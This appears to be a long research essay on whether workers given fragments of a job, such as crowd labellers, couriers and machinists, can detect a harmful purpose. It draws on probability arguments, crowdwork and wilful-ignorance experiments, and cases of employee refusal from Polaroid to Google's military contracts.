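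Even a good list of warning signs helps only if the right person sees them. In July 2025 Cadence, an American firm that sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to exporting to a Chinese military university that the United States had blacklisted over supercomputers linked to nuclear weapons research. The university had bought under another name. According to prosecutors, staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and hid it from the colleagues responsible for checking. The penalties came to more than $140 million. Some of a supplier's employees may therefore deceive the others, who are then in much the same position as SCOPE's machinists.

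Companies that make synthetic DNA to order have a similar problem to the trade department's, because a maker that checks only its own orders cannot see what a customer has bought from its competitors. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a way for DNA makers to share information about fraudulent or malicious customers. It also proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy only from makers that screen orders and verify who is buying. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making such screening compulsory. Sharing order information can reveal what a research company is working on, and makers are reluctant to show their customer lists to rivals. A government body could hold the information instead, provided that it keeps written records.

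## Can a worker work out the purpose from one fragment?

SCOPE's machinists could not have recognised a centrifuge from one aluminium part, so they would have had to infer the purpose from clues, such as a consultant taking back every drawing. How much a clue should worry a worker depends on how much more often it occurs in harmful work than in innocent work, and on how common harmful work is.

### What a clue is worth

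Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 task in 10,000 serves a harmful plan. A worker notices that the posting asks her not to tell anyone about the job. If such a request is three times as likely in a harmful task as in an innocent one, this clue has a likelihood ratio of 3.

Suppose that 100 in every million tasks are harmful, and that a request for silence comes with 30 per cent of the harmful tasks and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. The request then comes with 30 harmful tasks and 99,990 innocent ones, so a task that carries it has about a 0.03 per cent chance of being harmful. A worker who refused every such task would turn down 3,333 innocent tasks for each harmful one, and would lose about a tenth of her work.

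Before she notices anything, the odds that her task is harmful are 1 to 9,999. Each clue triples those odds, as long as the clues are independent, meaning that one clue doesn't make another more likely among harmful tasks or among innocent ones. One clue gives odds of 3 to 9,999. Five clues give 243 to 9,999, a probability of about 2.4 per cent (243 divided by 10,242). Ten clues give 59,049 to 9,999, or about 86 per cent.

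A worker needs nine such clues before harm is more likely than not, and she seldom sees that many in a task that lasts half a minute.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) cites earlier research which found that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, a freelance marketplace, involved abuse. There, a single clue of the same strength would raise the probability from 30 to 56 per cent. But most of that abuse was work that a worker can recognise from the description, such as opening accounts in bulk or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Ordinary-looking tasks that serve a harmful plan are presumably much rarer, but nobody can count them.

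### When one story explains every clue

Real clues are rarely independent. Suppose an app pays a courier to photograph a shop's front door. The client gives no name, wants the picture at exactly noon, wants the lock in the frame, pays more than usual and asks her to keep quiet. Then she reads that the client is an insurer checking on a shopkeeper who may have exaggerated a claim. An insurer making a discreet check might do all five things, so once she has allowed for that possibility, she learns hardly anything from the fifth clue that she hadn't learned from the first. A requester with something to hide can choose a cover story that accounts for all the clues at once.

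Such overlap makes a set of sources less informative. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources whose errors go together are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that this number often stays low however many sources are added. In the simplest case, every pair of sources has the same correlation, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If the correlation is 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

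The table applies that rule to the worker's clues, under the simplifying assumption that each clue is a reading with a normally distributed error.

| Clues noticed | Chance of harm, independent clues (%) | Correlation of 0.1 (%) | Correlation of 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 86 | 3.1 | 0.07 |
| 20 | over 99.9 | 16 | 0.08 |

Even a slight correlation brings ten clues down from 86 per cent to about 3. At 0.5, the second ten clues add almost nothing.

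Workers who compare notes learn little if they all have the same information. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) considers experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. Twenty couriers who have all read about the insurer are in that position, so if they all think the job is fine, that is only slightly more reassuring than hearing it from one of them.

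Closer attention also cannot help a worker distinguish tasks that look the same. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tasks is harmful, and that 1 in 100 innocent tasks comes from a client with a good reason for secrecy and looks identical to a harmful one on the worker's screen. Among 10,000 tasks, there are then about 100 harmless look-alikes and one harmful task, so even if the worker notices everything on the screen, the chance that a task of this kind is harmful is only about 1 per cent.

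### A fragment that reveals nothing

In theory, a fragment can reveal nothing about the whole. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them reveals all of it and any smaller number reveals none. It begins with an older puzzle, in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but five cannot. With ordinary locks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist one number instead.

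A version with a threshold of two shows how it works. The arithmetic uses a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, and the secret is 7. The person dividing the secret picks a random step, say 3. He adds it once to get Anna's piece, 10, and twice to get Ben's, 13, which is 2 on this clock. Anna knows the method and her own number. The secret could be 7 with a step of 3, 8 with a step of 2, or 0 with a step of 10. Because the step was chosen at random, all eleven possible secrets are equally likely, so she has learned nothing about which is correct. When she meets Ben, they count three hours from 10 to 2, so they know the step is 3 and subtract it from Anna's 10 to get 7. Higher thresholds work the same way with more random numbers.

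Anna's piece has a likelihood ratio of exactly one for every possible secret, so it doesn't change the odds. In the scientists' case, five people could pool their pieces and still have a ratio of one, but a sixth piece would reveal the whole secret.

Ordinary work cannot hide its purpose as completely as secret sharing can hide a secret, because a share can be useless on its own, whereas a worker has to understand her fragment well enough to do it. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians can see that they are pedestrians. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* calls a scheme insecure if each extra share gives an attacker more information, and nearly all divided work is insecure in this sense. If three people each get two digits of a six-digit door code, each has only 10,000 possible codes left to try instead of a million, and any two of them together have only 100. Companies that divide work to protect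 their own secrets accept that each worker will learn something. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) advises them to break a large job into pieces that each give "very little knowledge of the entire application", and to assign the pieces to different workers.

A requester with a harmful purpose can accept a fragment that reveals something about that purpose. When harmful tasks are rare, a fragment that is three times as likely to appear in a harmful task as in a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of three) protects him nearly as well as a fragment that is equally likely to appear in either.

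The purpose may also not appear in any single fragment. *On Sharing Private Data with Multiple Non-Colluding Adversaries* (2013) discusses datasets in which no single entry states the sensitive fact, but anyone who analyses certain entries together can infer it. It proposes distributing the entries so that no worker holds a revealing combination. The couriers who photograph the same shop door at different hours are in this position even if no one planned the division carefully.

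### The transcribers and the reporters

Ismail, one of Appen's Somali transcribers in Kenya, had many friends on the platform, and together they tried to work out why anyone would record a meeting and pay people to type it out. "We could not come to a direct conclusion," he says in the Pulitzer Center's account.

The model may explain why talking did not help. A firm building a voice assistant would have needed much the same transcripts as the military, so the recordings had a likelihood ratio close to one, and a hundred more would have had the same ratio. The language might have been a better clue, since American forces were fighting in Somalia, but a company that sold speech data in many languages would have wanted Somali anyway. The friends also had no client's name to look up. The case is an imperfect test because the reporters could not establish what Ismail's recordings were for, so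 the right guess is unknown.

On Toloka, the requester's name was often visible, which let reporters identify the surveillance companies. The tasks included drawing boxes around people in a security-camera still of a girls' dance class. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024) describes the work as "relatively innocuous, if creepy", and says the client's identity was what mattered. A name 10,000 times more likely to appear in a harmful task than in an innocent one would raise the odds of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about even, as much as eight or nine of the ordinary clues combined. But the name of NTechLab, one of the surveillance companies, meant little to most workers, and a worker earning pennies a task would have to look it up in her own time.

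In the Pulitzer Center's *How I Investigated the Gig Work Feeding the Global Surveillance Industry* (2024), Niamh McIntyre explains how the reporters worked. She was interested in Toloka because of its Russian origins and the Russian government's heavy use of face recognition, and soon found a first link to NTechLab. The team then searched YouTube, Reddit and Facebook for posts about Toloka and looked through them for tasks from NTechLab and Tevian. They entered each task in a spreadsheet with the client, any description, where it had appeared, who had posted it, the poster's apparent location and the date. They also wrote to hundreds of workers, and interviews with some of them helped confirm what the team had found in the posts. The project took about four months.

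The date column was the most useful. Two workers posted recordings of the same NTechLab task within a day of each other in September 2023, and one recording briefly showed news headlines from 4 September on the phone. The EU had sanctioned NTechLab that July.

According to Jasper Jackson, an editor on the story, the workers had gathered most of this evidence to share tips on how to do unfamiliar jobs. His remarks appear in GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, published by a network of investigative journalists. The reporters also had records of how police used face recognition, a connection no worker could have found by studying the dance class more closely. OVD-Info's database showed that the police had used it in detaining 454 people who protested in 2021 against Navalny's imprisonment.

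McIntyre started with a suspicion about one platform and then looked for two particular companies on it, so her starting odds were far better than 1 in 10,000. Her method works well for confirming a suspicion but would be much slower at finding a harmful client whom nobody suspected.

Groups of workers can sometimes do the same. Krystal Kauffman and other Mechanical Turk workers traced GeoHIVE to a defence contractor. They too started with a requester's name, along with pictures that one of them had found odd.

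### What a platform can see

A platform already has the records that the reporters had to piece together, since it stores every task with its requester, date and price. Baba, Kashima and colleagues (2013), in *Leveraging Crowdsourcing to Detect Improper Tasks in Crowdsourcing Marketplaces*, tested how well platform staff and workers spot tasks that break the rules on Lancers, a Japanese marketplace. They had two or three workers judge each of 3,000 tasks, 96 of which Lancers' staff had judged improper. They then trained software on these judgments. The software could also use facts about the requester, such as their reputation and whether they had proved their identity.

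Given one improper task and one proper task, software trained on the staff's judgments rated the improper one as more suspicious 95 per cent of the time. The figure was 75 to 82 per cent for software trained only on the workers' judgments, depending on how the researchers combined those judgments, and 96 per cent for software trained on both. The workers varied widely and tended to flag too much. The staff's opinions were also the standard for correct answers, which favours the staff. The impropriety was visible in the tasks themselves, such as one asking people to name anyone they suspected of welfare fraud, so the study is weak evidence about tasks whose purpose is hidden.

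The same limitation applies to Mehta and Deshkumar's more recent study of RentAHuman, a site launched in 2026 on which AI agents can hire people. Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of its 303 postings, and only one of the 52 was a false alarm. They wrote the rules after labelling the same postings by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The low share of false alarms also depends on abuse being common on the site. One false alarm among some 250 innocent postings is a rate of 0.4 per cent. On a million tasks of which 100 were harmful, the same rate would produce about 4,000 false alarms, or at least forty for each harmful task caught.

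A platform can do better than a worker by looking at an account's whole history. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted under three different names. A worker who looked up one name would have missed the other two, but the platform could see that all three belonged to the same account.

Even so, the platform may not know who is behind an account. Of the 303 postings, 300 were labelled as posted by a human, including all 99 that arrived through programming interfaces. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings from that market three months later and found 72 that named an agent or a bot as the requester. He warns that users or the platform supply these labels, and that they cannot show who designed a task, who benefited from it or who supervised it. He also grouped listings by the requester's displayed name, but two requesters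 can use the same name, and one can use several.

The platform is in much the same position as the worker when a requester spreads a job over several platforms. Suppose a plan leaves ten independent clues like those in the example, two on each of five platforms. Someone who saw all ten would put the chance of harm at 86 per cent, but each platform would put it at 0.09 per cent and reasonably do nothing. An authority that hears from several suppliers is better placed to judge, as Britain's trade department was in the supergun case.

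Part of a job can also take place outside any platform. The scammers who sent Lo-Letha Hall to collect a package ordered the trip through Uber but made their threats by telephone.

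## Do people behave differently when they know what the work is for?

A worker who learns the purpose of a job can refuse it, slow down, ask for more money or carry on as before, and she may work harder if the purpose is a good one. Researchers have tested most of these responses by giving people the same work with different explanations, or by giving them work that looked wrong and counting how many did it anyway.

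### Marking tumour cells

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of a good purpose. They hired 2,471 people in the United States and India on Mechanical Turk, and posted the job so that it looked like any other on the site. Each worker watched a video of about three minutes that they could not skip, passed a quiz and then clicked the centre of each of the ninety cells in an image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid ten cents, the second nine, and so on down to two cents. Workers could stop after any image.

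The three groups differed only in the explanation they got. One group heard that researchers had more medical images than they could label and needed help to identify tumour cells, and the video thanked them for their help. The second group got the same instructions, but with "objects of interest" in place of the tumour cells and no reason for the work. The third group got the second group's instructions plus a warning that nobody would keep their labels. The fourth row of the table is the product of two of Chandler and Kapelner's figures, and the other rows are their own figures.

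| | Cancer research | No reason given | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image (%) | 80.6 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| Labelled five or more (%) | 45.6 | 37.1 | 34.3 |
| Images per worker who labelled any | 7.12 | 6.11 | 5.94 |
| Images per 100 people who started | 574 | 466 | 429 |
| Cells marked to within two pixels (%) | 67.6 | 65.1 | 61.4 |
| Average pay per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

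Workers who were told the work was for cancer research did about 23 per cent more of it per recruit than those told nothing. They also accepted slightly lower hourly pay and were slightly more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance. Workers told that their labels would be discarded were nearly four points less accurate than those told nothing, but did almost as much work. Chandler and Kapelner had expected Indian workers to care less about the purpose, because more of them relied on the site for their main income, but they found no such difference.

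A requester with a good purpose therefore loses something by not stating it. But silence is weak evidence of a bad purpose, because the loss is small enough for an honest requester to overlook and most clients at Figure Eight stayed anonymous.

The true effect of a good purpose could be larger than these figures, because some of the workers who were given no reason supplied their own. One wrote that they had assumed the objects were cells. The effect could also be smaller, because the cancer group was thanked as well as given a reason, and the thanks may explain some of the extra effort. Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for people who stayed. They expect their results to apply to other short jobs but not to a choice of career.

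The purpose the researchers gave was also a cover story. They had adapted software from real breast cancer research, but they used ten doctored images that looked alike to study the workers' effort. One American worker told them it had been a privilege to work on something so important. A dishonest requester could presumably get the same extra effort with the same story.

### Copying a credit card

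Sometimes a worker's piece of a job looks wrong to her without any explanation. Lasecki and colleagues tested how many workers would help steal private information. They posted two tasks on Mechanical Turk under different requester names, each paying five cents. The first task sent workers to the second, where they typed out the text in a picture, and then asked them to report back. In all, 1,140 people took part once each, with at least 140 in each version.

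In the baseline version, workers only had to click a "done" button when they came back, and 73.8 per cent did. In two other versions, they had to give the first requester details they had copied from a picture of a credit card. When the picture was a computer drawing with an obviously invented number and the name "Card Holder", 62.1 per cent did so. When it was a photograph of a card that looked real, 32.8 per cent did.

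The first drop, of nearly twelve points, was not statistically significant. But the obviously fake card also did significantly worse than a handwriting task, for which the figure was 78 per cent, so even a drawing of a card may have put some people off. The second drop is much too large to be due to chance. About a quarter of workers had failed to return even when the job was harmless, so the realistic card put off roughly 41 more in every hundred. The remaining third did work for five cents that would be useful to a thief.

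Lasecki and colleagues also tried to get workers to give a wrong answer. They showed workers a badly written "fun", which could be read as "sun" or "gun", and told them to type "sun". 75 per cent completed the task, about the same as in the baseline. The most common answer was "sun", whereas workers given no instructions most often guessed "gun". When the picture showed a clearly written "length" with the same instruction, significantly fewer workers completed the task. Of those who saw the word, 28 per cent typed "sun" and the rest typed "length".

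Neither card belonged to anybody, so copying the realistic one did no more harm than copying the drawing. Workers were reacting to how the piece looked. If every piece of a harmful plan looks innocent, workers have nothing to react to and would presumably take part at about the baseline rate. For example, the courier who photographs a shop door at noon sees a door, and the workers who drew boxes for Project Maven saw buildings and trees.

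Even when workers recognise a bad task, their refusals may only delay it. When 32.8 per cent of workers comply, a requester has to find about three people for every card he wants copied, compared with 1.4 at the baseline rate, and he does not have to pay those who leave. To stop him, somebody would have to report the task and the platform would have to act. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that requesters could release sensitive tasks to reliable workers first and pay workers to report attacks.

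The experiment does not show why people dropped out. Some may have been protecting the cardholder, and others their own accounts on the site. It also took place on one platform, more than a decade ago and for very small sums, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for errands arranged through an app in 2026.

In a follow-up, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) again found that about a third of workers were willing to hand over information that might be sensitive, and that higher pay could double that share. Two thirds is not far below the 73.8 per cent who had completed the harmless version a year earlier, though the experiments were not identical. Many of the workers who refused at the lower rate seem to have been willing to do the task for more money.

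Pay also mattered when people weren't told what the work was for. For *It's all about the Benjamins*, Nicolas Christin and three colleagues asked people at home to download and run a program without telling them what it did. The program was harmless, but participants could not have known that. Of those who viewed the task, 22 per cent ran the program for one cent and 43 per cent for a dollar. This suggests that many people will do a task without knowing its purpose, and that more will do so for higher pay, although unusually high pay for a simple job is itself a clue about its purpose. The study is weaker evidence about whether people would risk harming others, because the main risk was to participants' own computers.

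### Choosing not to know

Workers in these experiments got only the information the researchers gave them, but in ordinary life a worker can often find out more and doesn't. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studies this with a game. A participant chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. One option also gives a second person $5, and the other gives that person $1. The participant isn't told which is which, but she can find out by clicking a button.

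*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44 per cent of participants chose without clicking. Many of them would presumably have given up the dollar if they had known it mattered, since participants who saw all the payments were significantly more generous. Not knowing gave them an excuse to take the money. This is a laboratory version of wilful blindness, though nobody in the game broke a law.

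Other researchers have repeated this experiment far more often than the microtask experiments. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it. Grossman and Hua found an avoidance rate of 45 per cent across fourteen studies, with rates in single studies ranging from 16 to 73 per cent.

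Much of this variation comes from how the choice is set up. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, ignorance was most common when participants had to click to see the payments, less common when they had to choose whether to see them, and least common when they would see them unless they declined. Time pressure and any cost of looking also make people less likely to look. Some studies, including some with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

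Microtask platforms combine several conditions that favour ignorance. Workers don't learn what a task is for unless they look, looking takes time they could spend on paid work, and no button reveals the answer. If nearly half of the participants in a laboratory won't click once to find out whether they are hurting someone, few workers will look up a requester for a task worth a few cents. That comparison may be unfair to the workers, because participants in the game know their choice may hurt someone, while a person drawing boxes usually has no reason to think so.

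People also avoid information for reasons other than selfishness. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports that 22.5 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, compared with 20.4 per cent when none of the money was theirs and they had nothing to gain from an excuse. Grossman and Hua think that inattention may explain a sizeable share of the ignorance in such games. This ignorance may also be easy to reduce. Bopp and Schnedler found that people invited to describe their aims and means were more likely to inform themselves, and acted more generously as a result.

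### Working for an unwelcome cause

The games above involve a single choice. Kajackaite (2015), in *If I close my eyes, nobody will get hurt*, tested chosen ignorance with people doing a job. At a laboratory in Cologne, 267 participants spent ten minutes matching letters to numbers for five euro cents a letter. For some of them, each letter also sent seven cents to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, which most people in a campus survey disliked. Participants could press a button for a twenty-second break, which paid four cents.

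Some participants knew from the start whether the association would get money. Others knew only that there was an even chance it would. Only some of this second group could choose to find out.

| What participants knew | People | Letters decoded | Breaks taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association not involved | 48 | 185 | 0.10 |
| Association gets money | 48 | 163 | 3.25 |
| Even chance, no way to find out | 44 | 161 | 3.95 |
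| Chose to find out: it gets nothing | 46 | 190 | 0.07 |
| Chose to find out: it gets money | 45 | 151 | 5.84 |
| Chose not to find out | 36 | 186 | 1.03 |

Participants who knew that they were earning money for the association decoded 12 per cent fewer letters on average than the baseline group, but most evidently kept working. Allowing for the breaks, the reduction cost them an average of about 95 cents out of some nine euros, and they still raised more than eleven euros each, on average, for a cause that most of them probably disliked. The averages may reflect a few participants who stopped altogether and many who changed nothing.

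Of the 127 people who could find out, 36 chose not to, and they worked as hard as if the association were getting nothing. The people who could not find out worked about as little as those who knew it was getting money. Kajackaite concludes that ignorance alone does not make people selfish, and that the people who choose it care less about the consequences. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference between these two groups, 186 letters against 161, falls just short of statistical significance, and the groups had only 36 and 44 people.

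If Kajackaite is right, workers who never had the chance to learn the purpose of a job might still be cautious about it. But the people in the laboratory were cautious because they knew there was an even chance of benefiting the gun lobby. A Toloka worker isn't told the odds, and if only one task in 10,000 is harmful, she would be right to ignore the risk.

The experiment also differs from most contested work because the letters were useless, and the objection was to a payment attached to them. Participants had heard that 93 per cent of those surveyed on campus saw the association negatively, so some may have slowed down because they thought the researchers expected it. A closer test of the labellers' position would give people the same photographs to mark, but tell some that the client makes cars and others that it makes military drones. None of the experiments described here did that, so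 we cannot infer from them how many of Maven's labellers would have stopped.

### Reading out the questions

A person can also know what is happening and do only a small part of it, as in one version of Milgram's obedience experiments. Milgram (1963) told participants that they were taking part in a study of learning and ordered them to give another person electric shocks. The machine had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks were fake, and the victim was working for Milgram.

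In one variation of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants only gave the word test while someone else working for Milgram delivered the shocks. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that 37 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage, and that they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible. Across 21 versions of the experiment, 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went to the end, according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014). It found that the directness of the relation between participant and victim was one of eight factors that affected this share.

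These participants were wrong about the purpose of the study, but unlike most unwitting participants, they believed they were helping to hurt somebody. The variation is therefore not evidence about ignorance, but it suggests that telling workers the purpose may not be enough if each does only a minor part and can regard someone else as responsible. For example, a worker who learns that the boxes she drew train a military system can still reason that she only drew boxes and that others are responsible for the system.

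The result comes from forty people in the early 1960s, so it calls for some caution. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique, accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior, but argues that Milgram reported them selectively and that readers have treated them as conclusive evidence about human nature.

Milgram's participants also had an experimenter in the room who told them to go on. Haslam and colleagues list his directiveness and his distance from the participant among the factors that mattered, and far fewer people obeyed when he gave his orders by telephone. Microtask workers can close the page, and two thirds of those who saw the realistic credit card never sent back its details. But they are much farther from whoever gets hurt than Milgram's participants were, and may never hear of that person.

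## What happens when workers find out and want to refuse?

Participants in these experiments who disliked what they were doing could slow down or stop. Employees in real jobs can also tell their colleagues, and a few groups have delayed or ended a project that way, though microtask workers have seldom done so.

### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google employees and crowd workers at Figure Eight both contributed to Project Maven, but only the Google employees found out while they could still object. After Gizmodo reported Google's part in March 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, they asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. The promise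 would presumably have covered Figure Eight, whose workers did not know what their work was for.

Nine Google engineers knew that an "air gap" would help the company win sensitive military contracts, and they refused to build it. The feature keeps one client's computers separate from everybody else's. Four current and former employees described the episode in Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, agreed to postpone the feature, and another said that the group got its scope reduced. Employees also called the refusal a catalyst for the larger protests, according to Gulf Times, which carried the same story. Google let its Maven contract with the Pentagon expire, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir.

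The engineers' influence and their colleagues' admiration probably protected them better than any rule did, but such standing has limits. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and it dismissed more in the following days.

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them from its DeepMind laboratory, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They warned that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Google signed a classified agreement hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026). The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but it gives Google no right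 to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Alex Turner, a researcher, tried to stop the deal from inside Google. His account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes senior managers' assurances that Google would not cave, a lunch with its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and a proposal that nobody evaluated. Once Google had signed, objectors could do little except leave. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that one director did so in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over the company's existing military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

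The employees probably failed in 2026 because they had nothing left to withhold. In 2018 the military wanted things that engineers had not yet built. By 2026 Google's Gemini models were finished, and Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. It had dropped Anthropic in February for seeking a clause against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI signed a classified deal soon afterwards. The employees also could not appeal to the pledge against building weapons that Google adopted after the Maven protests, because the company had removed it in February 2025.

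### A badge, an engine and a container

In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid in Massachusetts, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, noticed a sample identity badge for South Africa's Department of Mines on a company notice board. Black South Africans had to carry passes that controlled where they could live and work, and Polaroid's instant cameras produced photographs for the passes. Hunter and Williams formed a small group, handed out leaflets and called for a boycott.

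The Polaroid workers could withhold very little because the cameras were already on sale, so they relied on embarrassing the company. In January 1971 Polaroid announced that its distributor would stop selling to the South African government. The two organisers, Williams and Hunter, had no protection. Williams left, and Polaroid dismissed Hunter early that year. The distributor secretly kept selling to the government until November 1977, when *The Boston Globe* published evidence from a former employee. Polaroid then ended its business in South Africa.

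In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an engine inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, found that engines awaiting an overhaul came from the Chilean air force. Six months earlier its Hawker Hunter jets had bombed the presidential palace during General Pinochet's coup. Fulton refused to work on the engines, and his fellow trade unionists backed him, which made it hard for managers to punish anyone. Few other workshops could do the job, so the workers were withholding something the air force needed. The engines stayed in their crates until somebody removed them one night in 1978. Chile honoured three of the men in 2015, and the documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) tells their story. It is still unclear how many jets they kept on the ground.

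Since 2024 dockworkers at several Mediterranean ports have refused to handle arms bound for Israel. In October 2024 dockworkers at Piraeus, in Greece, blocked a container of ammunition. In June 2025 the French investigative outlet Disclose reported that a ship at Fos, near Marseille, was about to load about fourteen tonnes of machine-gun components for Haifa. Union members found the container and set it aside, and the ship sailed without it. The dockworkers at Fos had leverage because their union was strong and a ship cannot wait long for its cargo. But they stopped only one consignment, and the shipper could look for another route. Disclose also reported that earlier consignments had left through the port that year.

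The badge named a South African government department, and Fulton could tell whose engines he had. The dockworkers depended on reporters to tell them what the cargo was, since closed containers look much alike. Labellers are usually not given the client's name with a photograph, and they usually have no reporter to tell them where it is going.

### What a refusal costs on a platform

The longest record of disputes between microtask workers and requesters comes from Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Requesters there could keep finished work without paying for it by rejecting it. They had to give a reason, but Silberman and Irani, in *Operating an employer reputation system*, found that some typed only "X" or a full stop. Amazon refused to settle disputes. McInnis, Cosley and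 colleagues, in *Taking a HIT*, studied 1,092 comments by American workers about the site's terms and found that 437 were about rejection.

Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of her work that requesters had accepted. Most requesters turned away anyone below 99 per cent, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. One requester rejected more than 80 tasks done by Sherry Stanley, a worker in West Virginia. If a worker with 1,000 approvals and no rejections then had 80 tasks rejected, her rating would fall to 92.6 per cent, and she would need another 6,920 approvals to get back to 99 per cent. At thirty seconds a task, that is about 58 hours of work. Irani (2025) writes in *Turkopticon* that workers in this position had to take the worst-paid tasks to recover.

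Requesters could also block a worker, and Amazon warned workers that they might lose their accounts after several blocks. A requester could therefore damage the income of a worker who asked an awkward question. The complaints on record are mostly about pay, so it is unclear how often requesters used these powers against people who asked what their work was for. Irani quotes a worker's account of a requester who tracked down a reviewer's real name and threatened to report her to the authorities. The reviewer had posted bad reviews and complained to the ethics board that oversaw his research.

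Workers could lose their accounts without having annoyed anyone. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that Amazon began locking out hundreds of workers on 16 May 2024 without a proper explanation, apparently because of a payments fault. The lockouts were not a penalty for refusing work, but they gave workers who saw them a reason to avoid attracting attention.

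Boycotting a large requester might also cost a worker much of her income. Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 study in which a tenth of requesters posted 98 per cent of the tasks. McInnis and colleagues found that workers reduced their risk by choosing short, simple tasks with clear rules. Such tasks often reveal the least about their purpose.

A worker could skip a task, or return one she had started, without hurting her rating, and lost only the time she had spent on it. She could not return a task after submitting the work. A task she skipped or returned went to somebody else, who received no warning. When Krystal Kauffman stopped marking desert footpaths for GeoHIVE, other workers presumably marked the rest. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010) quotes a worker who wanted to return a task as defective "so it dings the requester's reputation and not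 mine".

Employees can also strike, but Amazon's terms made its workers independent contractors, and Irani notes that American courts have treated collective action by contractors as price-fixing. A boycott of a military client might be safer because it isn't about price, but few people working for cents could afford to find out in court. Workers on other platforms have often signed non-disclosure agreements, which make it risky even to ask a colleague what a project is for.

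### Reviews, forums and an association

Workers first protected one another in online forums. In 2010 the administrator of one forum, Turker Nation, listed kinds of task to avoid, including anything that asked for personal information. Later forums ran daily threads that sometimes passed a thousand posts. They also split repeatedly after quarrels, and Irani and her fellow researchers found that some workers feared that others might turn on them for discussing organising there.

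Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon as graduate students in 2008 and launched it in January 2009. Workers used the site to rate requesters on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication, and a browser extension displayed the ratings beside each task. By January 2016 it held 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. Irani writes that 20,000 workers a month used it at its peak, though according to the site's 2016 figures, about 1,000 people wrote reviews in an average month. The larger number may include people who only read reviews.

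The reviews gave workers some power. In an experiment that Silberman and Irani describe, requesters with good ratings attracted workers almost twice as fast as those with bad ratings, and paid effective wages about 40 per cent higher than other requesters did. A bad reputation therefore slowed requesters down but did not stop them, and they could escape it by opening an account under a new name.

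Turkopticon also had no rating for a task's purpose. A worker who discovered that GeoHIVE belonged to a defence contractor could have said so in a comment, but a military client that paid well could still have earned excellent scores. In 2015 Turkopticon's users drafted a form with a box for reporting a task as deceptive, but workers could have used it to report a hidden purpose only after somebody had uncovered it.

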